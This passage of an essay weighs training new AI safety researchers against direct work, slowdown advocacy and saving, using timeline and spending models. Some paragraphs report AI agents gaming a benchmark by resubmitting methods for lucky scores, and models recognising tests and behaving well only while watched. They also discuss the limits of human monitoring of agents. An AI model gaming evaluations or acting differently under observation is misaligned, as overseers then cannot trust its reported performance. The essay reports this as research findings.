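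Greenblatt doesn't conclude that the field should recruit fewer people. In another comment, he described capacity building among people concerned about the long-term future as "pretty underdone" and partly blamed funders. He mainly recommended general recruitment and retreats rather than technical fellowships, though he called programmes like MATS good.

### How much leverage does direct work need?

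Suppose there is a 40% chance that AI comes in two years and a 60% chance that it comes in ten. A mentor can either do research herself or train someone who needs two years before contributing. The trainee contributes nothing if AI comes in two years and eight years of work if it comes in ten, so her expected output is 60% of eight years, or 4.8 researcher-years.

Let k be the leverage of a year's work in the early scenario relative to the late one, and count a year of the trainee's work as equal to a year of the mentor's. The mentor's own research is then worth k in the early scenario and 1 in the late one. If training one researcher takes one mentor-year, direct work is better only if

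0.4k + 0.6 > 4.8,

which means that k must be above 10.5. If training takes four mentor-years, each of them yields only a quarter as much, or 1.2, and direct work is better as soon as k is above 1.5. The table gives the leverage that direct work needs at other probabilities.

| Chance that AI comes in two years | Training takes one mentor-year | Training takes four mentor-years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28 | 4 |
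| 40% | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| 60% | 4.67 | 0.67 |
| 80% | 1.75 | 0.25 |

A figure below 1 means that direct work is better even if effort has less leverage in the early scenario.

If k is between 2.5 and 5.7, as estimated above, and the early scenario has a 40% chance, training is better than direct work as long as each additional researcher takes less than about 1.7 to 3 mentor-years, depending on k. Fellowships took an estimated 0.03 to 0.6. Even if a mentor's year is worth three of a beginner's, that is at most 1.8 years of a beginner's work, so counting only mentors' time, training is better across almost the whole range. Including money raised the total to between 0.7 and 5.6 researcher-years, and at the upper end direct work is clearly better.

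The training lag matters even more than the mentor time required. With a lag of one year, the trainee contributes a year of work in the early scenario. If training takes one mentor-year, it is better however large k is, because the trainee does as much as the mentor would have done in the early scenario and nine times as much in the late one. If it takes four mentor-years, direct work is better only if k is above 2.5. High leverage on short timelines is therefore a strong argument against training that will finish too late, such as most doctorates, but a much weaker one against a fellowship that produces useful work within a year.

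### Would slowing AI down be a better use of the money?

The comparison so far treats the deadline as fixed, but a funder can also try to postpone it by paying people to design limits on AI development and persuade governments to adopt them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field, has moved most of its effort to this work. MIRI (2024) announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. Its leaders thought research on aligning AI with human goals was very unlikely to succeed in time, and wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans.

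When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median forecast was that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was nine years away. That is long enough to train a researcher and get several years of work from her. MIRI's leaders argued against relying on research both because AGI might be near and because they doubted that this work would be enough to solve the safety problem.

Lisa Thiergart, a member of MIRI's staff, dissented. She thought research was what MIRI did best over the medium and long term, and for the next one to three years she expected more from influencing decision-makers at AI companies than from regulation. A reader of the announcement objected that only about 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to the central problem and that many of them shared the same assumptions, so their lack of success was weak evidence that the problem was too hard.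 If that reader is right, the field needs more people with different ideas, which is a reason to train new researchers.

By December 2025, MIRI (2025) was supporting only a little alignment research of its own. It expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, including $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research, mostly about governance.

That budget allows a rough estimate of how much delay a funder would have to buy. With 1,100 people in the field, postponing the deadline by one month adds about 92 researcher-years. Spending the same $8 million on fellowships would add between 12 and 82 people, at the earlier estimates of $98,000 to $650,000 per additional researcher. With a one-year lag, they would produce between 15 researcher-years (at the high cost and h = 0.5) and 334 (at the low cost and h = 0.2).

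To match that, $8 million spent on slowing AI would have to postpone the deadline by between five days and just over three and a half months on average. A 1% chance of a ten-year halt, for example, is an average delay of about five weeks. The comparison counts everyone in the field as a researcher, and it leaves out mentors' time and any other benefit of a slowdown, such as more time for governments to prepare. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much delay such spending would produce, but the required amount is small enough that a funder should take this option seriously.

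### How likely is a slowdown?

A slowdown has much more support than it did when MIRI changed course. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, because the world might need "the option to buy time", but they did not ask for an immediate one. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours one Saturday that September.

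On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pre-training its next model from November until January at the earliest. Pre-training is the longest and most expensive stage of building a model. Smaller experiments continued, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve later ones, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* Also on 30 November, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities.

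These are small steps compared with a halt. An Axios article, also published by Ya Libnan as *AI leaders beg* (2026), pointed out that eleven weeks after Amodei first publicly called for a slower pace, there were no new laws and no real enforcement. Amodei now wants Congress to consider requiring companies to pause for 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, objects that start-ups, unlike large companies, could not afford to comply with such rules.

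Other countries would also have to take part. MIRI has collected Chinese statements since 2017 as evidence that China is willing to engage on global AI governance, but talking is a much smaller commitment than accepting inspections. A campaign for a treaty, like a doctorate, can take years, so superintelligence could arrive before it succeeds.

Anthropic's delay may also affect the value of training more directly. UA.News reported that dozens of Anthropic's engineers had moved from making models more capable to safety, security and related work, and that more than 100 others were moving. That is a large number compared with a field of about 1,100 people, and these engineers already know how frontier models work. Many will do engineering or compliance rather than research. But if other companies do the same, safety work will be less neglected on short timelines, which weakens one of the main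 reasons to think effort counts for more on them.

### What extra time would do for training

Delaying the deadline makes training more valuable. Suppose a slowdown guaranteed that the deadline would not arrive in the next year, after which the hazard rate returned to its previous level. For anyone with a training lag of at least a year, expected output would rise by 22% at h = 0.2 and by 65% at h = 0.5. At h = 0.5, the expected output of someone with a one-year lag would rise from 1.2 researcher-years to 2. The rest of the field would also get more work done, so each researcher-year would add a little less.

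A six-week delay would raise expected output by about 6% at h = 0.5, but only if it pushed back the deadline. A delay at one company may not do that if its competitors carry on.

Slowing AI also requires trained people. The employees' statement calls for technical and governance tools that don't yet exist, and MIRI wants to work out how to verify what AI chips are doing and which laws would require such checks. It also planned to mentor more newcomers who might contribute to this work. A funder who favours a slowdown therefore has a reason to pay for governance fellowships now, even if she has given up on training more alignment researchers.

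## Will AI do the research before trainees can?

AI systems could overtake new researchers long before superintelligence arrives, even if a slowdown postpones it. When Bergal defended her team's grants in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* in 2026, one reader replied that maybe half of the people who took up AI safety over the following year would never catch up with frontier AI systems in research ability, because the systems would improve faster. The reader expected AI to be as good as top experts in 2028, and would already have started giving less priority to the earliest stages of recruitment, where people first hear about the field.

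This argument needs weaker assumptions about AI than the argument from superintelligence. AI only has to do a beginner's research better than the beginner, which could happen while experts are still better than AI.

Replies under the essay disputed the guess on two grounds. One was that newcomers can fill gaps in their knowledge with the same AI systems that might overtake them, and that nobody needs five years of research experience to contribute. The other was that very little of the field's value comes from research, while most comes from helping people understand what is happening with AI and what they could do about it, and some from building tools that help governments or companies coordinate.

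The first reader accepted that the argument applies much less to policy and communication. But they still thought people who couldn't contribute to research would be held back, because mentors and collaborators would gain nothing from working with them. They also expected that another agent could soon do the job of someone who manages a group of AI agents without knowing much about AI safety.

The reader guessed, without giving data, that half of a fellowship's trainees never add anything. If so, the average expected output for trainees with a one-year lag falls from 4.1 researcher-years to about two, at a hazard rate of 0.2. That is still well above the low estimate of what it takes to train one additional researcher (0.7 researcher-years), but further below the high estimate (5.6) than before. The guess therefore supports the weak claim against training but not the strong one.

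### Helped by AI, then replaced by it

A person who is worse at research than AI can still be useful. Her contribution is the difference between what she and AI produce together and what AI would produce alone. AI tools that assist her increase the joint output, while AI that can replace her increases what AI would produce alone.

The table follows a trainee with a one-year lag. The figures are invented. They are in researcher-years at today's productivity and assume that spending on computing is the same with or without her.

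| Year | She and AI together | AI without her | What she adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (training) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 8.0 | 7.7 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 0 |

By year 4, AI working alone does two and a half times as much research as a person does today, so by that measure it has overtaken the trainee. She still adds more than she could have in a year without AI, because she does the parts that AI does worst. A year later her contribution collapses, but she and her agents produce twice as much as before, so anyone judging her by her publications would wrongly think she was more useful than ever.

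Over the six years she adds 4.7 researcher-years. Without AI tools she would have added five, one for each year after her training, so the two effects almost cancel. They don't cancel if she trains more slowly. If her training takes three years, she adds 1.8 researcher-years instead of three, and if it takes five, she adds nothing instead of one. AI moves the most valuable years of a research career closer to the present, so it strengthens the case for short training beyond what a near deadline does alone.

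A funder can include replacement by AI in the earlier formula by adding a second hazard rate. Suppose the rate is 0.2 for superintelligence and 0.3 for AI taking over the trainee's kind of research before then, for a combined rate of 0.5. To offset her expected loss of output, AI tools would have to multiply what she adds in each remaining year by 3.4 with a one-year lag, or by 11 with a five-year lag. Someone who uses the tools well could conceivably achieve a 3.4-fold gain, but an elevenfold gain would probably require AI capable enough to do the research without her.

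### Research that AI agents already do well

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested AI agents on a common kind of safety research. For each of ten known faults of language models, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train the fault out of a small open model. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and falling for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

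The agents started from a survey of the literature. Each proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score based on three to five standard tests, and tried again. They could read one another's results and continued for up to two days. A method failed if it made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. For all ten faults, the agents' top method also improved the model's score on another test they hadn't been told about. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

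Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with people on seven of the ten faults. They collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each written a paper on at least one of the faults. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after 6.4 hours on average. The researchers earned $150 an hour, so an idea could cost up to $1,200. Five agents, at about $4 an hour each, beat the best human idea for roughly $130, plus the cost of the chips.

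The result is bad news for trainees who plan to do this kind of work, because a fellow who starts in January 2027 would not have 2.5 years of experience until mid-2029. But the comparison favored the agents. The researchers had to submit an idea without testing it, while the agents could learn from each result. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, against about four human ideas per fault, and the best of many noisy scores is usually partly luck. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both improved the model and passed the check on its other abilities, so the agents had little to beat. On the other four, they needed 8.6 hours. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. They suggest that people choose or build the tests, let agents search for promising methods, and then refine what the agents find.

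In a second comparison, which is harder to dismiss, Chen and colleagues gave 30 groups of agents a human idea to start from and let 30 others choose their own direction. The two sets did about equally well. On these problems, having an experienced researcher tell the agents where to begin had no detectable benefit.

The agents depended on earlier human research. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods used one approach, which built on a 2023 paper. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey in a single trial, the agents achieved 21% of the possible improvement instead of 29%. If agents can reuse the field's past ideas this easily, it becomes less valuable to hire someone to apply those ideas again and more valuable to hire someone to find new ones.

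All ten faults already had good tests, and the agents would have had no target without them. When the agents could use only one test for a fault, their methods did not carry over to others. Some dangerous faults may be too new or too rare for anyone to have written a test. Others may appear only when a model works on its own for days, so each attempt would take far longer than half an hour. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvements last after extensive further training on other tasks.

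Chen did this work as an Anthropic fellow, so the experiment also shows what someone on a fellowship can do with AI agents. The agents ran the experiments, but people thought of the study, checked the tests and decided what counted as cheating. This mattered because 39 of the 1,601 attempts cheated, mostly by resubmitting the same method to try for a lucky score.

### Research at which they still fail

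Much research has no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike what it was trained on. The agents, again running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and paid computing for experiments. The papers' authors then reviewed the results as they would any submission.

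Both authors rejected the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without human help, apart from one software fault that the organisers fixed. They had reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and run hundreds of experiments. Their first ideas were much like the authors' own initial ideas.

The agents failed at deciding what to do with those ideas. They tested the ideas on small or artificial datasets, abandoned the ambitious ones when early results were disappointing, and presented the failures as findings. One agent had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent. When automated reviewers criticised their drafts, they added caveats instead of changing their approach. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all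 the same failures.

This evidence is encouraging for a trainee, but weak. It covers only two questions, and the reviewers, who had already answered both in their own way, knew that AI had written the papers. More importantly, no human beginner tried to answer the same questions in six days. The agents' work fell short of a top conference, but so did the work of more than half of MATS's spring 2024 extension scholars in roughly their first year.

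The result may not last either. Stronger models already exist, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about engineering predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, which did not happen. Most of these experts therefore underestimated the agents at engineering, the part of research where AI was improving fastest.

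The agents' judgement might improve quickly too. Automated reviewers found many of the same flaws in the two papers as the human experts did. If AI can tell good research from bad, developers can use its verdicts to train better research agents. But both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether the automated reviewers recognised poor work or would have rejected any paper.

### What the companies' own figures measure

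AI companies have better data on their own research than outsiders do, but most of their public claims are about AI helping researchers rather than replacing them. In July 2026 OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 81-page report on the model doesn't mention this. Even if the claim is accurate, it doesn't show how much the model would have achieved without the researchers.

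The same problem affects estimates of how much AI speeds up a whole company, such as METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace, or the much smaller change in OpenAI's data. In the year-by-year example, output grows every year, whether the researcher is becoming more useful or becoming redundant. To tell which is happening, a company would have to give some projects to agents alone and compare them with similar projects that also had people. The estimates also cover all AI development, most of which isn't safety research.

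Chen and colleagues came closer to measuring whether AI can replace researchers inside a company. They had Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model, create training data to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best one scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults. The version Anthropic released, after its full programme of alignment training, scored 72%. Sonnet 5's result is impressive for 60 hours' work, but it was trying to raise its score on that audit, whereas Anthropic's training had to make the model behave well in many other ways. The early version had also already received some training relevant to alignment.

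Developers may automate capabilities research sooner than safety research. Lermen (2026) argues in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that capabilities research has clear measures of success, such as whether code runs or a proof is correct, and that a model can't fake doing well on them. Honesty is harder to score because a model that recognises a test may behave well only while the test lasts, and models often recognise tests without mentioning it. When Anthropic examined the internal workings of one model, Claude Mythos Preview, it found signs of such awareness in 29% of test transcripts, although the model mentioned it in only about 1%. Safety research also involves unsettled questions, such as what it would mean for a system to be aligned.

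If Lermen is right, superintelligence may arrive while safety research still needs people. A trainee would then be less likely to become redundant but would have fewer years to work.

### What automation does to beginners

In MATS's interviews from late 2025, employers reported that senior engineers get much more out of AI tools than junior ones do, which is evidence against the plausible reply that these tools speed up learning. Senior engineers notice when AI has designed a program badly and correct it, while junior engineers often accept what they get, and somebody has to rewrite it later. In terms of the year-by-year example, a beginner who can't spot AI's mistakes adds little to what AI would have done without her, however much she produces with it.

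The interviews recorded employers' impressions of how well juniors work, not how fast they learn. A beginner who can run ten experiments in the time one used to take may develop good judgement sooner, but she may also learn less from each experiment if she never has to find out why it failed.

MATS divides researchers by what they do best. Iterators run experiments quickly within an established line of research, connectors start new lines, and amplifiers manage projects, support other researchers and turn technical results into action. When MATS interviewed technical employers, they mostly wanted iterators, but a majority expected connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI takes over more of the daily experiments. Someone who starts a fellowship in January 2027 and needs a year to become useful would enter the job market at about the time these employers expected that change.

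This also affects what mentors get out of training. A fellow who runs experiments for her mentor makes up for some of the time spent supervising her. If an agent will run the same experiments for a few dollars an hour, that help matters less, and the mentor has to value the fellow mainly for what she will do later. The first reader's point about mentors and collaborators is strongest here, because beginners might struggle more to find supervision long before AI can do everything they might eventually learn to do.

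### Which skills keep their value?

Checking AI's work looks like a natural job for people. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated safety research could go badly wrong even if the AI systems doing it aren't trying to sabotage it. Some important tasks are vague and hard to supervise, so the results could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor AI notice. A company would then be confident that its next system was safe when it wasn't.

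But people can't check everything, and training more of them would barely help. Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents would generate about a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day, while 1,000 people reading full time could get through about 100 million words. That is roughly one part in ten thousand, and doubling the number of readers would only raise it to two. People who know which claims a safety case depends on, or who can build automated monitors that flag the right ones, would add far more than extra readers. Lermen also warns that people stop checking carefully once an automated process has been right a few times.

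The table ranks types of work by how long people are likely to keep contributing to them. The order is a judgement, and the evidence is much better for the top of the table than for the bottom.

| Work | How long people are likely to add something | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code and running experiments | Shortest | Agents did nearly all of it in both experiments |
| Inventing fixes for faults that have good tests | Short | One study with a generous comparison, on small models and short training runs |
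| Choosing questions and recognising when an approach has failed | Longer | Agents failed on two papers, but newer models may do better |
| Finding unknown faults, building tests and checking research that has no clear score | Longer | Mostly argument, with little direct testing |
| Policy, communication and work inside institutions | Possibly longest | Opinions of employers and people in the field |

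The last row depends partly on who is allowed to make decisions. Legislators and company directors are people, so someone who has earned their trust may stay useful even after AI can write better briefings. Employers told MATS that good policy work depends on building relationships with opponents and accepting partial victories, which people learn mainly through practice. This is a reason to expect these skills to stay useful, but none of these studies tested AI on them.

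Engineering will probably lose its value before other research skills do. In early 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the arrival of an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project. If that forecast is right, a programme that mainly taught people to write research code would be preparing them for about a year of work.

The ranking weakens the reply that training is quick. Fellows become useful within a year largely because they can run experiments on a question their mentor has chosen, and AI is taking over that work first. It usually takes years to learn to judge which questions matter, or to learn how a government agency really makes decisions. Training can still be quick for people who learned this elsewhere, such as an experienced scientist from another field or an official with ten years in government, because they mainly need to learn about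 AI and its risks. A talented student with neither background may learn the technical material faster but have less to add by the time she finishes.

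## What do models of charitable spending recommend?

The funder in the opening example had a fixed sum to give away this year, but most funders can also invest their money and give it away later. Saving is therefore a third option besides direct work and training. It resembles training because both delay useful work in the hope of getting more of it later, and both fail if the deadline comes first. Several people have modelled how quickly a fund concerned about AI should spend.

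### Spending at most 5% a year

Dickens (2021), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, modeled a group of donors who decide once a decade how much of their capital to spend on safety research and invest the rest in the market. The donors don't know when AGI will arrive or how much research will make it safe, so Dickens gave each unknown a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of high values. If they have funded enough research by the time AGI arrives, humanity survives and the value of their remaining money is its logarithm. Otherwise, everyone dies and the money is worth nothing. The best plan maximizes the expected value of the remaining money.

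| Median date of AGI | Best spending rate |
|---|---|
| Ten years away | 5% of capital a year for a decade, then 1–2% |
| Around 2050 | About 3% a year at its peak |
| A hundred years away | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

In Dickens's model, shorter timelines favour faster spending, but the recommended rate stays at or below 5% a year even when the median timeline is only ten years. Dickens called it a toy model and mainly wanted to test the intuition that a near deadline calls for faster spending.

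### Spending up to 35% a year

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) gives a much higher figure. In its model, a single funder controls all the money for reducing AI risk and divides her spending between research and influence to maximise the probability that AGI goes well. Research includes technical knowledge and skilled researchers. Influence is the degree of control that people concerned about safety have over how companies and governments develop AGI.

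The model has four steps:

1. The fund, M, grows with interest and shrinks with spending. Interest starts at 20% a year, the rate at which Cook estimated that money in effective altruism had been growing, and falls towards 8.5%.
2. Spending x a year on research adds x^0.3 to the stock of research, so doubling the spending adds only 1.23 times as much. Influence has even steeper diminishing returns and loses about a quarter of its stock each year. It also becomes more expensive as more groups compete for it.
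3. Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. The probability of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again.
4. The funder chooses the spending schedule that maximises

U = ∫ p(t) × Q(t) × exp(-dt) dt,

where p(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time t, Q(t) is the probability of success if it arrives then, and d is a discount rate of 2% a year, mainly for other catastrophes.

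The table gives the best average spending rate for 2022–2030. The figures for the hard cases are approximate because Cook and Corlouer's text gives slightly different values in different places.

| Chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022 | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (easy) | 25% a year | 18% | 15% |
| 10% (medium) | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| 4% (hard) | 35% | 8% | 5% |

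The hard row varies most because of the S-shaped curve. If safety is hard and AGI is distant, early spending barely raises the chance of success, so the fund does better by growing until it can pay for the steep part of the curve. If the median AGI date is 2030, the fund doesn't have time to grow that much.

Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital a year on AI risk but were spending at most 3%. Compared with spending a constant 4%, the best schedule improved the objective by 39% in the medium case with a 2030 median. With a 2050 median, the improvement was about 12% in the easy and medium cases, but less than 2% in the hard case.

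These results assume that AGI arrives without warning. In another version of the model, the funder learns six months beforehand that AGI is coming and can spend a tenth of her money in that time. This improved the objective by 36% and, surprisingly, also raised the best spending rate before the warning. But the results with a warning are unreliable because they depend on the units of money. Research spending has an exponent of 0.3 before the warning and 0.05 after it, and the model doesn't adjust for units. Counting in thousands of dollars instead of millions therefore makes spending before the warning look about eight times as productive, but spending after it less than three times as productive.

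### Why do the two models disagree?

The most important difference between the models is what happens to unspent money. In Dickens's model, it keeps its value if humanity survives, and each dollar is worth more the fewer are left, so the donors hold a lot back. In Cook and Corlouer's model, unspent money is worthless once AGI arrives. When Dickens assumed this in an earlier draft, the best plan spent a much larger share each decade, sometimes everything. Timelines don't explain the gap between the models' recommendations, because Dickens's shortest median was about 2031 and Cook and Corlouer's was 2030.

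The models also differ in whether money can make up for lost time. In Dickens's model, donors can turn any amount of money into research instantly. In Cook and Corlouer's model, spending $10 million a year for ten years produces five times as much research as spending $100 million in one year, leaving interest and depreciation aside, so a fund that waits can't catch up. Cook and Corlouer's model is closer to how research works, since a large late grant can't hire researchers who haven't been trained.

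The percentages also exaggerate the gap, because the funds grow at different rates. A fund that grows by 20% a year and spends 25% shrinks by about 5% a year. Dickens usually assumes a real return of about 5%, so a fund that spends 5% stays the same size.

In November 2022 Cook added a simulation that allowed for uncertainty about nearly every input. The best constant spending rate was 4–6% a year, and the best plan with one change of rate was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. He ran few samples and warned that the results were preliminary, but they suggest that 35% is right only for someone confident that timelines are short and the problem is hard. His original estimates for the model's inputs, of which there are about 40, were also rough. He said he had spent at least five minutes thinking about each estimate, "sometimes no more".

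### How much is a better forecast worth?

Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, extended the model that December to estimate how much a funder gains by correcting her timeline. He compared a short timeline, with a median of 2027, and a medium one, with a median of 2039. According to his summary, moving from near certainty in the medium timeline to the short one, and replanning, raises utility (the discounted probability that AGI goes well) by 40%, while the reverse move raises it by 20%.

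His worked example shows the opposite pattern.

| The funder was certain of | She now accepts | Utility under the old plan | Utility under the new plan | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium timeline | Short timeline | 0.178 | 0.213 | 20% |
| Short timeline | Medium timeline | 0.127 | 0.172 | 35% |

Cook also writes in his discussion that the largest gains go to people who are wrongly confident in short timelines, so he probably reversed the two directions in his summary. The pattern in the example makes sense because a funder who wrongly expects AGI in 2027 spends her money early and has little left for the 2030s. If she wrongly expects it in 2039, she has still paid for some work by 2027.

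If a funder's credence in the short timeline changes by less than ten percentage points, she gains almost nothing by replanning, and even a move from 40% to 60% makes replanning worth very little. A funder who already divides her money between short and long timelines therefore doesn't need to revise her budget after each new forecast. But a funder who has cut training because she is almost certain that AGI will come soon should check that belief carefully.

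### Counting people as well as money

Cook and Corlouer built a second model that is more relevant to training. It tracks the community's capacity, which includes people, skills, trust and some kinds of knowledge as well as money. In the model, capacity grows by 40% a year at first and later by 20%. The community can use up capacity on direct work, which Cook and Corlouer call crunching. This work helps immediately but keeps only 37% of its usefulness after two years.

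The best plan uses a smaller share of capacity than of money, because capacity grows faster. The community should use 5–10% of its capacity a year for direct work if the median date for AGI is 2030, and at most about 3% if it is 2040 or 2050. It should use capacity fastest after the most likely year for AGI. The model assigns almost no probability to AGI in the first few years, but Cook and Corlouer acknowledged that a higher probability would raise the initial rate.

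Mistaken certainty is also more harmful in this model, because capacity used too early would otherwise have grown faster than invested money. In Cook's example, a community that moves from certainty in the short timeline to the medium one gains about 45%, compared with 35% in the model of money.

But unlike money, a researcher is still there after a year of direct work, and may be better at her job. The capacity model treats her as partly used up, so it overstates how much direct work reduces later capacity. Dickens noticed this when a reader of his 2021 essay asked about labour. He changed his model so that people who did research stayed in the field, apart from 3% who left each year, while capacity building increased their number by 20% a year. With AGI expected around 2050 and only 1% of the necessary people available, the best plan in the new model was to do nothing but build capacity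 for three decades. He wasn't sure that he had modelled the problem correctly.

Neither model includes a training lag, which makes capacity building look too good. Suppose capacity would grow at a rate of 0.4 a year if new people could recruit and train others immediately. If they need L years first, the growth rate, s, is the solution of

s = 0.4 × exp(-sL).

The growth rate falls to 0.30 with a one-year lag and to 0.17 with a five-year lag. If the hazard rate, which measures the risk that the deadline arrives, is 0.2, growth exceeds it with the one-year lag but not with the five-year lag, so waiting increases the expected amount of direct work only in the first case. At a hazard rate of 0.5, growth is too slow even without a lag. The lag therefore matters most at intermediate hazard rates, as it did for the mentor deciding when to stop teaching.

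### What do the models say about training?

None of the spending models treats training as a separate choice with its own lag. Cook and Corlouer's main model includes trained researchers in the stock of research, and money spent on them counts immediately. Their 5–35% range therefore covers training and direct work together, and they don't say how to divide the money between the two.

The Center for AI Safety's models account for the delay before trainees do research, and for trainees who leave the field or would have done safety work anyway. In July 2023, *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* compared student programmes with funding researchers directly, using quality-adjusted research years per million dollars as the measure.

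| Use of the money | Quality-adjusted research years per $1 million |
|---|---|
| Research stipends for undergraduates | 340 |
| Funding an exceptional scientist for one year | 170 |
| Student group at a top university | 140 |
| Funding an exceptional doctoral student for five years | 35 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship for high-school students | 4.7 |

The undergraduate stipends scored 18,000 before the adjustments for time. That score fell by 98% after adjustments that discounted later research, accounted for people leaving AI, and counted early-career work as less productive. The stipends were still twice as cost-effective as paying the scientist. Many of the inputs are guesses by the Center's staff and people who run such programmes, and the Atlas Fellowship had aims besides research.

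The Center's calculation has no explicit deadline, but one can be added. The calculation's 20% yearly discount on later research is mostly there for other reasons, so a hazard rate of 0.2 for the deadline can be added to it. If a stipend holder starts useful research after two years and continues at a steady rate, the stipends' score falls from 340 to about 120. If useful research begins only after a doctorate, eight years from now, the score falls to about 36. The scientist's score falls only to about 155, because all her work happens in the first year. A deadline that is probably only a few years away therefore moves the scientist ahead of the stipends.

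The scientist is an unusually good alternative, though, because the Center assumed that she was ten times as able as the average machine-learning researcher and that the grant moved her from irrelevant to highly relevant work. With average ability, she would score about 15, well below the stipends in either case. So funders should first pay exceptional researchers to redirect their work, if they can still find any. Otherwise, they may do better to fund students, even on fairly short timelines.

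These figures describe money spent today, so they don't show whether a funder should train people this year, save the money and train them later, or stop. Answering that would require a model that combines the Center's training lag with Cook and Corlouer's probability distribution for AGI, and nobody appears to have published one.

### Which inputs are out of date?

Nobody appears to have rerun the 2021 or 2022 model with forecasts from 2025 or 2026, although several of the 2022 model's inputs have clearly changed.

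| Input | In 2022 | Since then | Effect on the best spending rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of AGI | Earliest median 2030 | Some forecasters give about even odds of comparable AI before 2028 | Higher |
| Money for AI risk | $4 billion | New donors may have far more | Higher |
| Growth of the fund | 20% a year, falling to 8.5% | AI investments have done very well | Higher in the model, but disputed |
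| AI's contribution to research | None | Agents run experiments cheaply | Probably lower, because money buys more research later |
| Effect of spending on the date | None | A slowdown has much more support | Unclear, but a larger share for influence |

The $4 billion was a share of about $32 billion, more than half of which belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX collapsed within weeks of publication. According to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's donors may now have $400 billion between them for all causes. If 15% of that went to AI risk, the share Cook and Corlouer assumed, the fund would be fifteen times as large. In their model, a fund ten times as large should spend at a much higher rate, because it can reach the steep part of the success curve immediately.

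In May 2026, Dickens proposed a simpler rule, based on a current timeline, in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*. He wanted to give the same amount every year until the singularity, after which his money would no longer matter. If the singularity were five years away, he would give 20% of his starting wealth each year, and if it were ten years away, 10%. If the two dates were equally likely, he would give 15% a year for five years and then 5% a year. With a median date seven years away, he would give about 20% in the first year.

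The rule is simple enough to apply to the forecasts in this debate. The amount to spend in the first year is the average of 1/t, where t is the number of years until the deadline. As before, the calculation extends Lifland and colleagues' estimate of the risk for 2027 to later years.

| Forecast | Share of starting wealth to give in the first year |
|---|---|
| Ord, median 2038 | 13% |
| Dickens, median seven years away | About 20% |
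| Lifland and colleagues, at 35% before 2028 | 57% |
| Lifland and colleagues, at 65% before 2028 | 80% |

Using only Ord's median of 2038, roughly twelve years away, would give about 8%. Uncertainty about the date raises the figure because an early date would require much faster giving. That uncertainty also makes slow training more valuable, so a funder who is unsure of the date has reason to spend quickly and to put some of the money into slow projects.

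Dickens assumed equal yearly giving, so the rule can't show whether it is wise. He reasoned that early donations have more time to compound, while later donors know more, and that someone unsure which matters more should spread donations over time. He also left out investment returns. A reader objected that funds specialising in AI might return 50–100% a year. Dickens replied that a few very good years are a poor reason to expect more, because other investors have seen the same results and prices have probably adjusted.

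### Should large donors wait for the intelligence explosion?

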